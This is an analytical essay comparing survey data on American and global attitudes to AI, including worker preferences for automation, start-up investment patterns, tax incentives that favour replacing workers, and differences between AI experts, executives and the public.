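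Some people who use AI also think it is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February survey, 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Even if every non-user thought so, the other 12 percent of adults would be chatbot users. Rutgers researchers also found that 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI.

People who feel they know more about AI tend to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned and 12 percent were very excited, compared with 31 percent and 3 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Adults in households earning more than $200,000 were also more likely to be very excited than those in households earning under $50,000 (16 percent compared with 4 percent). Wealthier people are perhaps more likely to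 own shares in AI companies or to have jobs in which AI helps them.

Young adults are the clearest example of people who use AI heavily without being enthusiastic about it. Fifty-seven percent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, twice the share of older adults. But when Pew asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over. Ortutay and Sanders also report more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

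YouGov's results appear to contradict this. Adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think AI was moving at about the right pace, by 28 percent to 18, and more of them expected AI to be good for their own lives than bad. The polls may disagree because they group ages differently. YouGov's younger group includes people in their thirties and early forties, who appear to be the most enthusiastic. In Quinnipiac's poll, 12 percent of millennials, born between 1981 and 1996, were very excited about AI, three times the share among people born later. The youngest group was also the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81 percent expecting AI to reduce opportunities. So the under-30s are at least as wary as everyone else, while people slightly older have more mixed views.

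### Has opinion soured since 2023?

Questions about the pace of AI vary too much in wording to show a trend. Questions about harm are better for this, because two pollsters have repeated theirs. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a question, asked jointly with Bentley University, in which people can also answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

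| Share choosing "more harm than good" | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, all adults | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup, ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University, all adults | – | – | 44% | 55% |

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in a year is too large to be chance. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the 2025 poll was about as precise, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.7 points (3.3 times the square root of 2). Other answers moved the same way. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share who think AI will do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

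In Gallup's longer series, opinion among all adults improved after 2023, peaked in 2025, and then returned almost exactly to where it had started. Quinnipiac began asking its question in 2025, near that peak, so the steady decline in its figures may be a return to earlier levels. The two polls' levels also differ because Gallup offered a middle option, "equal amounts," which 52 percent of its respondents chose, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or give no opinion.

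Young adults are the exception. They were less negative than the population as a whole in 2023 but more negative by 2026, after a rise of 20 points in two years. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30 to 20 percent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports the same shift on another repeated question, about whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited.

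Of the three questions, the one about concern and excitement has the longest history. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited. Most of the increase came before September 2025, when Pew published results showing that the figure had already reached half. Americans who complain in 2026 that AI is moving too fast are therefore probably expressing a worry that goes back several years, unless they are under 30.

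### Other countries

All of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, surveyed in spring 2025. According to IT-Online, a South African technology site, a median of 34 percent of adults across those countries were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. The most worried publics were in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned.

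At the other end, 16 percent of South Koreans and 19 percent of Indians were more concerned than excited, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries, so low concern often goes with mixed feelings. Some low concern may also go with unfamiliarity, as a median of 14 percent had heard nothing at all about AI.

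Many people worldwide are ambivalent about AI, and young people are again the most ambivalent. In a 32-country survey published in June 2026 by the polling company Ipsos (2026), people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI, at 52 percent on average, and also the most likely to be excited, at 56 percent. Ipsos also found that attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived. In the United Kingdom, however, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern.

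"The public" usually means Americans, which makes sense if the question is what the US government owes its voters. But American developers sell their models around the world, and AI's risks and cures would also cross borders. Adding India, which has roughly four times as many people as the United States, would lower the share of the public that is mainly concerned to about 25 percent, half the American figure.

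These results don't mean that most of the world wants AI to go faster. Pew and Ipsos asked people in these countries how they felt about AI, and someone can be excited about it and still want its makers to slow down. Pew's survey also left out China, where DeepSeek and other developers are based, so it doesn't measure public opinion on the other side of the race that Trump invokes. A solid majority of Americans wants a slower pace, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say the same of people worldwide.

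## Which uses of AI do people want, and which are being built?

Most people who think AI is moving too fast still want something from it. A developer could disappoint them even after slowing down if it built the wrong things first, or win some of them over with cures for diseases without slowing down. To judge AI's direction, we need to compare the uses people want with what companies build.

### Welcome and unwelcome uses

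Americans are most comfortable with AI that searches large amounts of data for patterns. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 74 percent thought AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70 percent in detecting financial crime, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). They were also open to AI that helps develop new medicines. But in personal matters, 73 percent saw no place for AI in advising people on their religious beliefs, and two-thirds wanted none of it in their love lives, according to a news report on the survey, *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*.

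Most people would accept some help from AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 13 percent would let it help them a lot with day-to-day tasks and 60 percent a little, while 27 percent would refuse. But people may find it easier to welcome AI into other people's jobs, such as weather forecasting, than into their own.

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) about their hopes for AI and its use in their own jobs. When people chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, 48 percent included curing diseases and 36 percent included helping people with disabilities. Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular choices. For most of the 14 kinds of work task in the survey, a majority wanted no AI involvement. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in that part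 of their own work.

Doubts about quality explain some of this reluctance, since people were more open to AI on tasks they thought it did well. Fear of job losses probably explains some of the rest, since 64 percent worried about them, more than about any other harm on the list. Anthropic sells AI for use at work, so it had no reason to exaggerate these findings.

### What users ask for

The wishes of people who already use AI are more personal. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The largest group, 19 percent, mainly wanted AI to take over routine work so they could concentrate on more valuable tasks. Another 14 percent mainly wanted help managing their lives, and 11 percent mainly wanted more free time. Only 9 percent mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty.

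Users may care about cures as much as everyone else does. The interviewer asked users what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, which invites a personal answer, whereas the national survey listed cures as an option. Users and the public differ more clearly on emotional support. The public ranked therapy near the bottom of its hopes for AI, but 13 percent of the interviewees described emotional support they had already received from it. Those who valued this support were also three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

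Users are also more optimistic than the public. Anthropic classified 67 percent of the interviewees as positive about AI, while in a Pew survey 16 percent of Americans said AI would have a positive effect on society (Gizmodo, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*). These figures can't be used to measure the gap, because the questions differed and the interviewees had found Claude worth using.

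People also may not always pay the most for AI to do the tasks they most want to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel and communication averaged about 2.4, workplace tasks 1.96, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. But the median one-time price people would pay was $15 for workplace tasks and $5 for travel. A company choosing between those two by price would build the workplace agent first, even though people want to delegate more of their travel tasks.

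Some participants wanted AI to do only part of a task. One was happy for AI to find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." But only 9 percent of the written answers explicitly reserved that kind of control, while 48 percent asked AI to carry out the task itself. The sample was small and unusually keen on AI. More than half used language models at least daily, so the wider public would probably hand over less.

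### Which tasks workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of what people want with what companies build. The Stanford University team took task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether automation threatened their job, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

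Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 out of 5 for 46 percent of the tasks. Tax preparers rated scheduling client appointments 5, and payroll clerks rated correcting past pay errors 4.6, but editors rated writing stories and articles 1.6. In arts, design and media, only 17 percent of tasks averaged above 3. Workers who wanted a task automated said in 69 percent of cases that they hoped to free up time for more valuable work.

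Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how well AI at the time could do each task. Shao and colleagues used the two ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers want AI to do it | Experts think AI can do it | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red Light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6% |

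One of the tasks is preparing, monitoring and adjusting operational budgets, which some computer scientists do alongside their research. They gave it an average rating of 4.17, which means they want AI to do it. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the university's institute for human-centered AI, lists monitoring budgets among the tasks that AI could not yet do. The task therefore belongs in the R&D Opportunity Zone, where Shao and colleagues want more research. If the experts had thought AI capable of it, the task would have been in the Green Light Zone, where Shao and colleagues recommend using AI.

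Models have improved so much since early 2025 that many tasks have probably changed zones. When AI becomes able to do a task, the task moves from R&D Opportunity to Green Light if workers want it automated, and from Low Priority to Red Light if they don't. The choice of which tasks to automate therefore matters more as models improve. If AI could do all 844 tasks and workers' wishes stayed the same, 56 percent would be in the Green Light Zone and 44 percent in the Red Light Zone.

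Workers also wanted to stay involved. On 47.5 percent of tasks, they rated the level of collaboration needed between person and AI higher than the experts did. A developer could choose a task that workers want AI to help with and still give them less say over it than they would like.

### Do start-ups build what workers want?

To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues looked at companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 AI companies from a list of 5,156. The model then matched a company to a task if it judged that people who do the task were among the product's main intended users. For example, a start-up selling budgeting software to research managers would count as a match in the R&D Opportunity Zone. Forty-one percent of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers don't want automation.

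Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch, but those two zones contain 44 percent of the tasks, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would have landed there about that often. The start-ups seem to pay little attention to what workers want, but there is no sign that they seek out the work people would rather keep. Stanford HAI makes the result sound worse by describing the 41 percent as a share of tasks that turned out to be unwanted or impossible.

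The matches also can't show whether a product replaces workers or assists them. A drawing program for graphic designers counts as unwanted if designers don't want AI to do their drawing, even if they would still do the drawing themselves with the program. A company that sells employers a substitute for designers might not count at all, because designers are not its users.

Workers' ratings are noisy too. People who rated the same task disagreed so much that differences between tasks account for only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings, after adjusting for who the raters were. With about eight ratings per task, most of the difference between two tasks' averages would come from who happened to rate them. When Shao and colleagues kept only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, the sizes of the zones barely changed, so the overall shares are more reliable than the position of any single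 task, including the budgets.

Even if the ratings were perfect, workers are not the only people whose wishes matter. Ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage a 1.5, the lowest rating of any task, but a passenger waiting for a suitcase probably doesn't care whether a person or a program finds it. An AI system for tracing baggage might be very popular with passengers, who far outnumber the agents, even though the agents don't want it.

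Start-ups also don't represent frontier developers well. Many build on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which doesn't decide what each start-up does with it. A general model could use the same skills to trace a suitcase, check a budget or design a ring. Frontier developers still influence the direction of AI through the tasks they train models to do and the scores they publish, such as those on the Remote Labor Index, which gives no credit for partial help.

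Benchmarks give a closer view of developers' aims. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the whole US labor market. Agent development centers on programming, while most human work and economic value lie elsewhere. This fits the explanation that developers make the fastest progress on tasks that are easy to score. It doesn't show that people object, because the paper compares benchmarks with jobs and economic value, not with what people want.

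### Newer studies and a better test

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing aims directly. They asked 202 workers about 171 tasks and found that the tasks most exposed to AI, judging by patents, tended to be the ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. They also asked 197 developers what an AI system for the same tasks should be like. Developers favored polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. This difference in aims is real, but it concerns an assistant's manner, not whether to replace anyone. The developers came from an online survey platform and mostly held ordinary software, data and IT jobs, so they may have little in common with the leaders of a frontier company.

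Other researchers have used the Stanford ratings to give developers different targets. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tests for AI agents, covering 35 professions and based on the work that people most want to delegate. One test has an agent check facts against source materials, a task that reporters would like to hand off. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the ratings to weight each item in a benchmark. Neither project repeats the original survey, so both depend on what workers thought in early 2025.

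A better test would start by finding out how much computing power, staff time and money frontier companies devote to training AI for each kind of work, and whether the resulting products replace people or assist them. Researchers would then ask a representative sample about the same kinds of work, once as workers and once as customers. They would have to tell respondents about likely prices and job losses, because almost anyone will welcome a benefit that seems to have no drawbacks. Finally, they would compare the result with what random choice would produce, a comparison also needed to interpret the 41 percent figure. Most of this is ordinary survey research, but only the companies have the spending figures.

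### Why markets may favor replacing workers

If start-ups ignore workers' wishes, they presumably do so for profit. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who also worked on the study of workers' wishes, argues that the incentives to replace workers are stronger than they should be. He traces the problem to researchers, managers and governments.

Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable and can easily tell when they have reached it. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the work around what people and machines could do together. Labor is the largest cost in almost every company, so the savings are easy to see. A manager who replaces a worker counts the wages saved, but not the harm to the worker's community if the worker can't find another job. Because this harm is an externality,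 replacing the worker looks better to the company than it is for society as a whole.

Employers who can do without workers do not have to offer them a share of the gains. As workers lose economic power, they also lose political influence, and with it the means to change the rules. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a human.

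Taxes can make the problem worse. Brynjolfsson notes that in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on income from work and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Employers also owe payroll tax on wages but not on software. If a firm could process its invoices either with a worker who uses an AI assistant or with AI alone, it would owe payroll tax only if it used the worker.

| Yearly cost | Worker with AI assistant | AI alone |
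|---|---|---|
| Wage | $60,000 | $0 |
| Software | $10,000 | $74,000 |
| Total before tax | $70,000 | $74,000 |
| Payroll tax | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total cost to the firm | $76,000 | $74,000 |

Without the payroll tax, the firm would save $4,000 by keeping the worker. With the tax, it saves $2,000 by replacing the worker, and the government loses $6,000 unless the worker finds similar work elsewhere. The tax changes the decision only because the two options cost nearly the same. If AI alone cost $30,000, the firm would choose it with or without the tax.

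A developer that sells what its customers order will build software that replaces workers, even if it doesn't want them replaced, because employers pay for the software. The products would then differ from what the public wants, although the developer's aims might not differ much from the public's. This excuses OpenAI less, because its Charter made building AI that outperforms people at work part of its goal.

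In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology brings shared prosperity only when workers and citizens have enough power to influence how employers use it. In early industrial Britain, for example, wages lagged behind output for decades. On this view, the direction of AI depends on who chooses it, and good intentions at a few companies would not be enough to ensure shared prosperity.

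### Could anyone steer it, and should they?

Steering AI toward assisting workers rather than replacing them requires telling the two apart, which is difficult. An agent that processes a bookkeeper's invoices replaces her at that task but assists her with the rest of her job. Brynjolfsson concedes that the distinction is clearer in theory than in practice, so he sees some appeal in broad tax incentives and training rather than rules about particular technologies. Researchers featured by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy prefer to think of automation as a range from none to partial to full. They consider simple tasks with few steps the best candidates for full automation.

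Technology that saves labor can also create jobs. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers in an hour, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose. Such technology can also raise or lower pay. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), the economist David Autor argues that counting the tasks exposed to automation misses how differently it affects experts and non-experts. If AI does the easy parts of a job, those who remain may need more expertise and earn more, whereas automating the hard parts lets more people do the job, perhaps for less money.

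Customers also have a stake, since a rule that protected ticket agents from baggage-tracing AI could leave passengers waiting longer for their suitcases. A classic result in economics supports the tax difference. It implies that governments should tax capital less than labor, because investment makes workers more productive in the long run. But Brynjolfsson thinks the benefits of widely shared prosperity could justify taxing capital more than labor.

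*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) offers a way to choose between steering technology and sharing out its gains. In its model, an innovation's value to workers depends on how well it complements labor, how well off the affected workers are, and how large labor's share is in producing the goods involved. An earlier draft (2021) gives intelligent assistants as an example of technology that helps workers. Steering helps more where the social safety net works badly, because people who lose their jobs there get less support.

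But Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering first rise as technology devalues labor and then, past a certain point, decline. Governments then do better to rely more on redistributing income, and any remaining steering should aim increasingly at people's well-being and less at their productivity. For example, preserving a bookkeeper's role makes sense while her work is still worth nearly what it costs, but once AI can do it for almost nothing, she may be better off with a share of the savings.

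None of this is an argument for a slower pace. Brynjolfsson writes that "the solution is not to slow down technology" but to remove the excess incentives for automation. A truck driver who fears losing his job to a driverless truck would gain more from a truck that made his work easier, or from a share of the money that driverless trucks save, than from a few years' delay.

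## Do the people who work on AI hold different views from the public?

Several research teams have asked AI specialists and the public similar questions. The specialists expect much more good from AI than the public does, but both groups worry about many of the same harms. Most of the specialists work at universities, so their answers are weak evidence of what the people who run frontier developers think.

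### Hopes and fears

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom the Pew Research Center surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

| Share of each group who | Experts | Public | Difference in points |
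|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
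| Think AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Experts and the public differ by an average of about 50 points on the four questions about benefits and 14 points on the five about harms. Some of this contrast probably comes from the wording, because Pew asked people to predict the benefits but mostly asked how concerned they were about the harms. An expert can be highly concerned about biased hiring software without expecting it to be common. When Pew asked for a prediction, 35 percent of the public and 15 percent of experts thought AI's overall effect on the country would be negative. That 20-point gap is larger than most of the gaps in concern, but half the gap in positive predictions.

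Experts were more optimistic than the public about jobs overall, but more pessimistic about jobs for truck drivers. Only 39 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public. But 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

Almost three-quarters of the experts were men, and men were more hopeful than women among both the experts and the public. Among experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50 percent of the experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56 percent, so the sex ratio accounts for only six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

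Experience with AI may explain more. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. But even among people who had used one, 61 percent of experts found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33 percent of the public. Perhaps chatbots suit a researcher's work better than a cashier's. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested another reason to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. People chose to use the internet and smartphones, she said, but they often don't know when they are dealing with AI. Experts may not appreciate how remote AI seems to others. Seventy-nine percent of them thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of Americans thought they themselves did.

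People can want the same things and still disagree about what AI will do. Suppose a hospital manager and a nurse both want shorter waiting times, but only the manager believes AI will shorten them. The manager will want AI sooner, and a good trial could settle their disagreement. A trial wouldn't settle it if the manager wanted to cut staff and the nurse wanted to keep them. Most of Pew's questions are about what people expect, so differences of 50 points are weaker evidence of different aims than they look.

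### The worries of 4,260 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 AI researchers working in 92 countries. It compares their answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public.

Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Thirty-six percent of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers. But when asked to pick possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the survey of researchers was global, while the survey of the public was British and a year older. However, researchers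 based in the UK gave much the same answers as the rest.

The team also asked researchers to say, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. Three percent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or the effect on jobs (7 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence.

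A person's top worry, however, is a poor measure of how dangerous they think AI is. Someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about scams, which are already happening. Another 4 percent of the researchers named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and some of them may have had extinction in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40 percent of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. O'Donovan's team criticizes that survey for assuming that researchers can forecast such things. The criticism is fair, but even inaccurate forecasts show that many researchers consider a catastrophe possible.

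Only 1.6 percent of the researchers named speed as their top worry, while 1 percent worried most that progress would stall. Nearly two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast, but pollsters asked them about speed directly. Perhaps few of them would mention it unprompted either, so the comparison is not good evidence that researchers are happier with the pace.

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, distinguishes hope from fear more clearly. Bao's team sorted scientists and members of the public into five types by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

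| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The labels suggest that the positive type sees high benefits, the skeptical type sees high risks, and the ambivalent type sees both. If so, scientists are more than twice as likely as the public to see high benefits (62 percent versus 26 percent, combining the positive and ambivalent types) and about as likely to see high risks (50 percent versus 47 percent, combining the skeptical and ambivalent types).

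*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic experts and the public differ over AI's risks as well as its benefits. Studies find disagreement about benefits more consistently than disagreement about risks, but that doesn't mean the two groups have the same fears.

### What should developers be allowed to do?

Answers to questions about rules are better evidence of aims because they show what people want to happen. Experts and the public seem to agree here too. In Pew's surveys, 56 percent of experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. And 55 percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in companies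 to develop AI responsibly.

AI researchers and the public agree less about particular restrictions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could perceive and have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

| Share who agree | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
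| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |

Researchers and the public gave the same median answer, 2050, for the year by which such a system would be as likely as not to exist, so different forecasts can't explain these gaps. Different views of the danger may explain some of the disagreement, since 59 percent of the public but 46 percent of researchers thought systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Still, 78 percent of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems, a slightly higher share than among the public.

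Many researchers also have different priorities from the companies. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Given a choice, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), while 23 percent preferred the direct pursuit. OpenAI's Charter makes AGI the company's mission, so on this question most of the society's members seem closer to a cautious public than to OpenAI. But 76 percent thought that scaling up then-current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some may have considered the pursuit futile rather than dangerous, and they could change their minds as models improve.

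AI practitioners and the public also seem to disagree clearly about consent over training data. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available material, much of it copyrighted, without explicit consent. Sixty-four percent of practitioners and 90 percent of the public were opposed, while 31 percent of practitioners and 4 percent of the public were in favor.

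These percentages are hard to generalize because of how Loakman and Lin recruited participants. They used university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged people to pass the survey on. People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to open and share such a survey. Most participants were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the "public" group worked in technology. Participants were also unusually pessimistic. Forty-six percent of the practitioners and 83 percent of the public group thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and only a third of the practitioners were positive about its long-term effect, compared with 56 percent of Pew's experts.

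The disagreement over consent almost disappears in the larger survey, where 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of those in industry thought companies should need creators' explicit permission. In a separate poll, 37 percent of the UK public agreed. A quarter of the public answered "don't know," compared with only 5 percent of researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission. O'Donovan's team also gave researchers the option of a system in which creators can opt out, which suited people who dislike the current practice but think individual permission is unworkable. Loakman and Lin's participants could only express more or less opposition.

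### Executives and investors

Executives and investors control budgets, which researchers rarely do. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans want from companies, surveys executives, investors and the public every quarter. Its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives results from April 2026 for 105 corporate leaders, 102 institutional investors and 1,000 adults.

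| Share of each group who | Public | Investors | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Expect large-scale job losses within two to three years | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Expect a negative effect on the environment | 35% | 57% | 47% |
| Want more than 5% of AI investment to go to displaced workers | 58% | 43% | 17% |

The corporate leaders were the most hopeful group but were more worried about the environment than the public was. Investors were even more pessimistic about some harms: 82 percent expected AI to worsen unemployment, compared with about 58 percent of the public. Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public* (2026), which covers a later survey from July, reports that all three groups were more concerned about safety and security than about US competitiveness.

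Executives and the public disagree more about how much companies should spend on AI safety and who should benefit from the profits. Quartz reports that in the first survey, in fall 2025, the public and investors wanted companies to devote more than 5 percent of their AI budgets to safety, while most executives planned to spend 1 to 5 percent. In April, 63 percent of the public put investing in the workforce among their top three uses for profits from AI, and 57 percent chose lower prices. Corporate leaders favored research and development (72 percent) and returns to shareholders (54 percent). This is strictly a difference in aims, because shareholders and customers can agree on what AI will do and still disagree about who should get the money.

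The exact levels are less reliable. Just Capital found that 70 percent of the public expected AI to be a net positive, but only 17 percent of Pew's respondents expected a positive effect on the country. Pew asked about 20 years rather than five and let people answer "equally positive and negative." Even among those who took a side in Pew's survey, only a third were positive, so the samples may also differ. Just Capital's figure for investors went from 80 percent in fall 2025 to 94 percent in January and 76 percent in April. Just Capital (2025) reached investors through the Robin Hood Foundation for the first survey and through NewtonX by the third, which may explain part of the change.

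These executives also run many kinds of companies, most of which presumably buy AI rather than build it. They make plans that affect workers, but they don't decide when OpenAI trains its next model.

### Few of the experts work at frontier developers

Two-thirds of the experts Pew surveyed worked at a college or university, and 21 percent, or about 213 people, worked at private companies, which could be banks, start-ups or frontier developers. Forty percent of the sample were students. Of the researchers O'Donovan studied, 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations.

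In Pew's survey, experts at private companies were slightly more hopeful than academics, with 63 percent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55 percent of academics. They differed more on trust. Sixty percent of academics had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. O'Donovan's team likewise found that researchers at firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. If this pattern extends to frontier developers, their staff are even further from the public on hope and trust than experts as a whole.

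Their fears are harder to guess. In O'Donovan's survey, 5 percent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Those who considered it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who join a company to build AGI presumably think it can be built, so they may be both unusually afraid of the worst outcomes and unusually keen on speed. Some employees signed the letter asking for ways to slow AI, but we can't tell from it how many employees want such measures.

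Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They could answer "never," "eventually, but not soon," "soon, but not as fast as possible," or "as fast as possible." Most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon." People in industry were more divided, with 36 percent preferring rapid development. In a separate survey by the Future of Life Institute, only 5 percent of Americans wanted expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But only 16 percent of Field's sample worked in industry, so the 36 percent is about six people, and most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

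Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Twelve percent of the experts Pew tried to contact completed its survey, and the rates for Field and O'Donovan were 10 and 7.6 percent. Of the experts who answered Pew, 56 percent were positive about AI's effect on the country. If only 40 percent of those who didn't answer would have been positive, the figure for all the experts would be 0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × 40, or about 42 percent. Experts would still be much more hopeful than the public, but the gap would shrink from 39 points to 25.

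The surveys by Pew, O'Donovan and Dreksler also date from 2024. Models have since become able to do much of the work of AI researchers, which could easily have changed researchers' views on job losses or the pace of AI.

### Asking the people who decide

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the views of AI's leaders with those of the public. It drew on *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people on its 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI, 43 of whom were chief executives or founders, and compared their hopes and fears with the views of 330 American adults. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and emphasized regulation. Among the influential figures, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires had more in common with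 the public.

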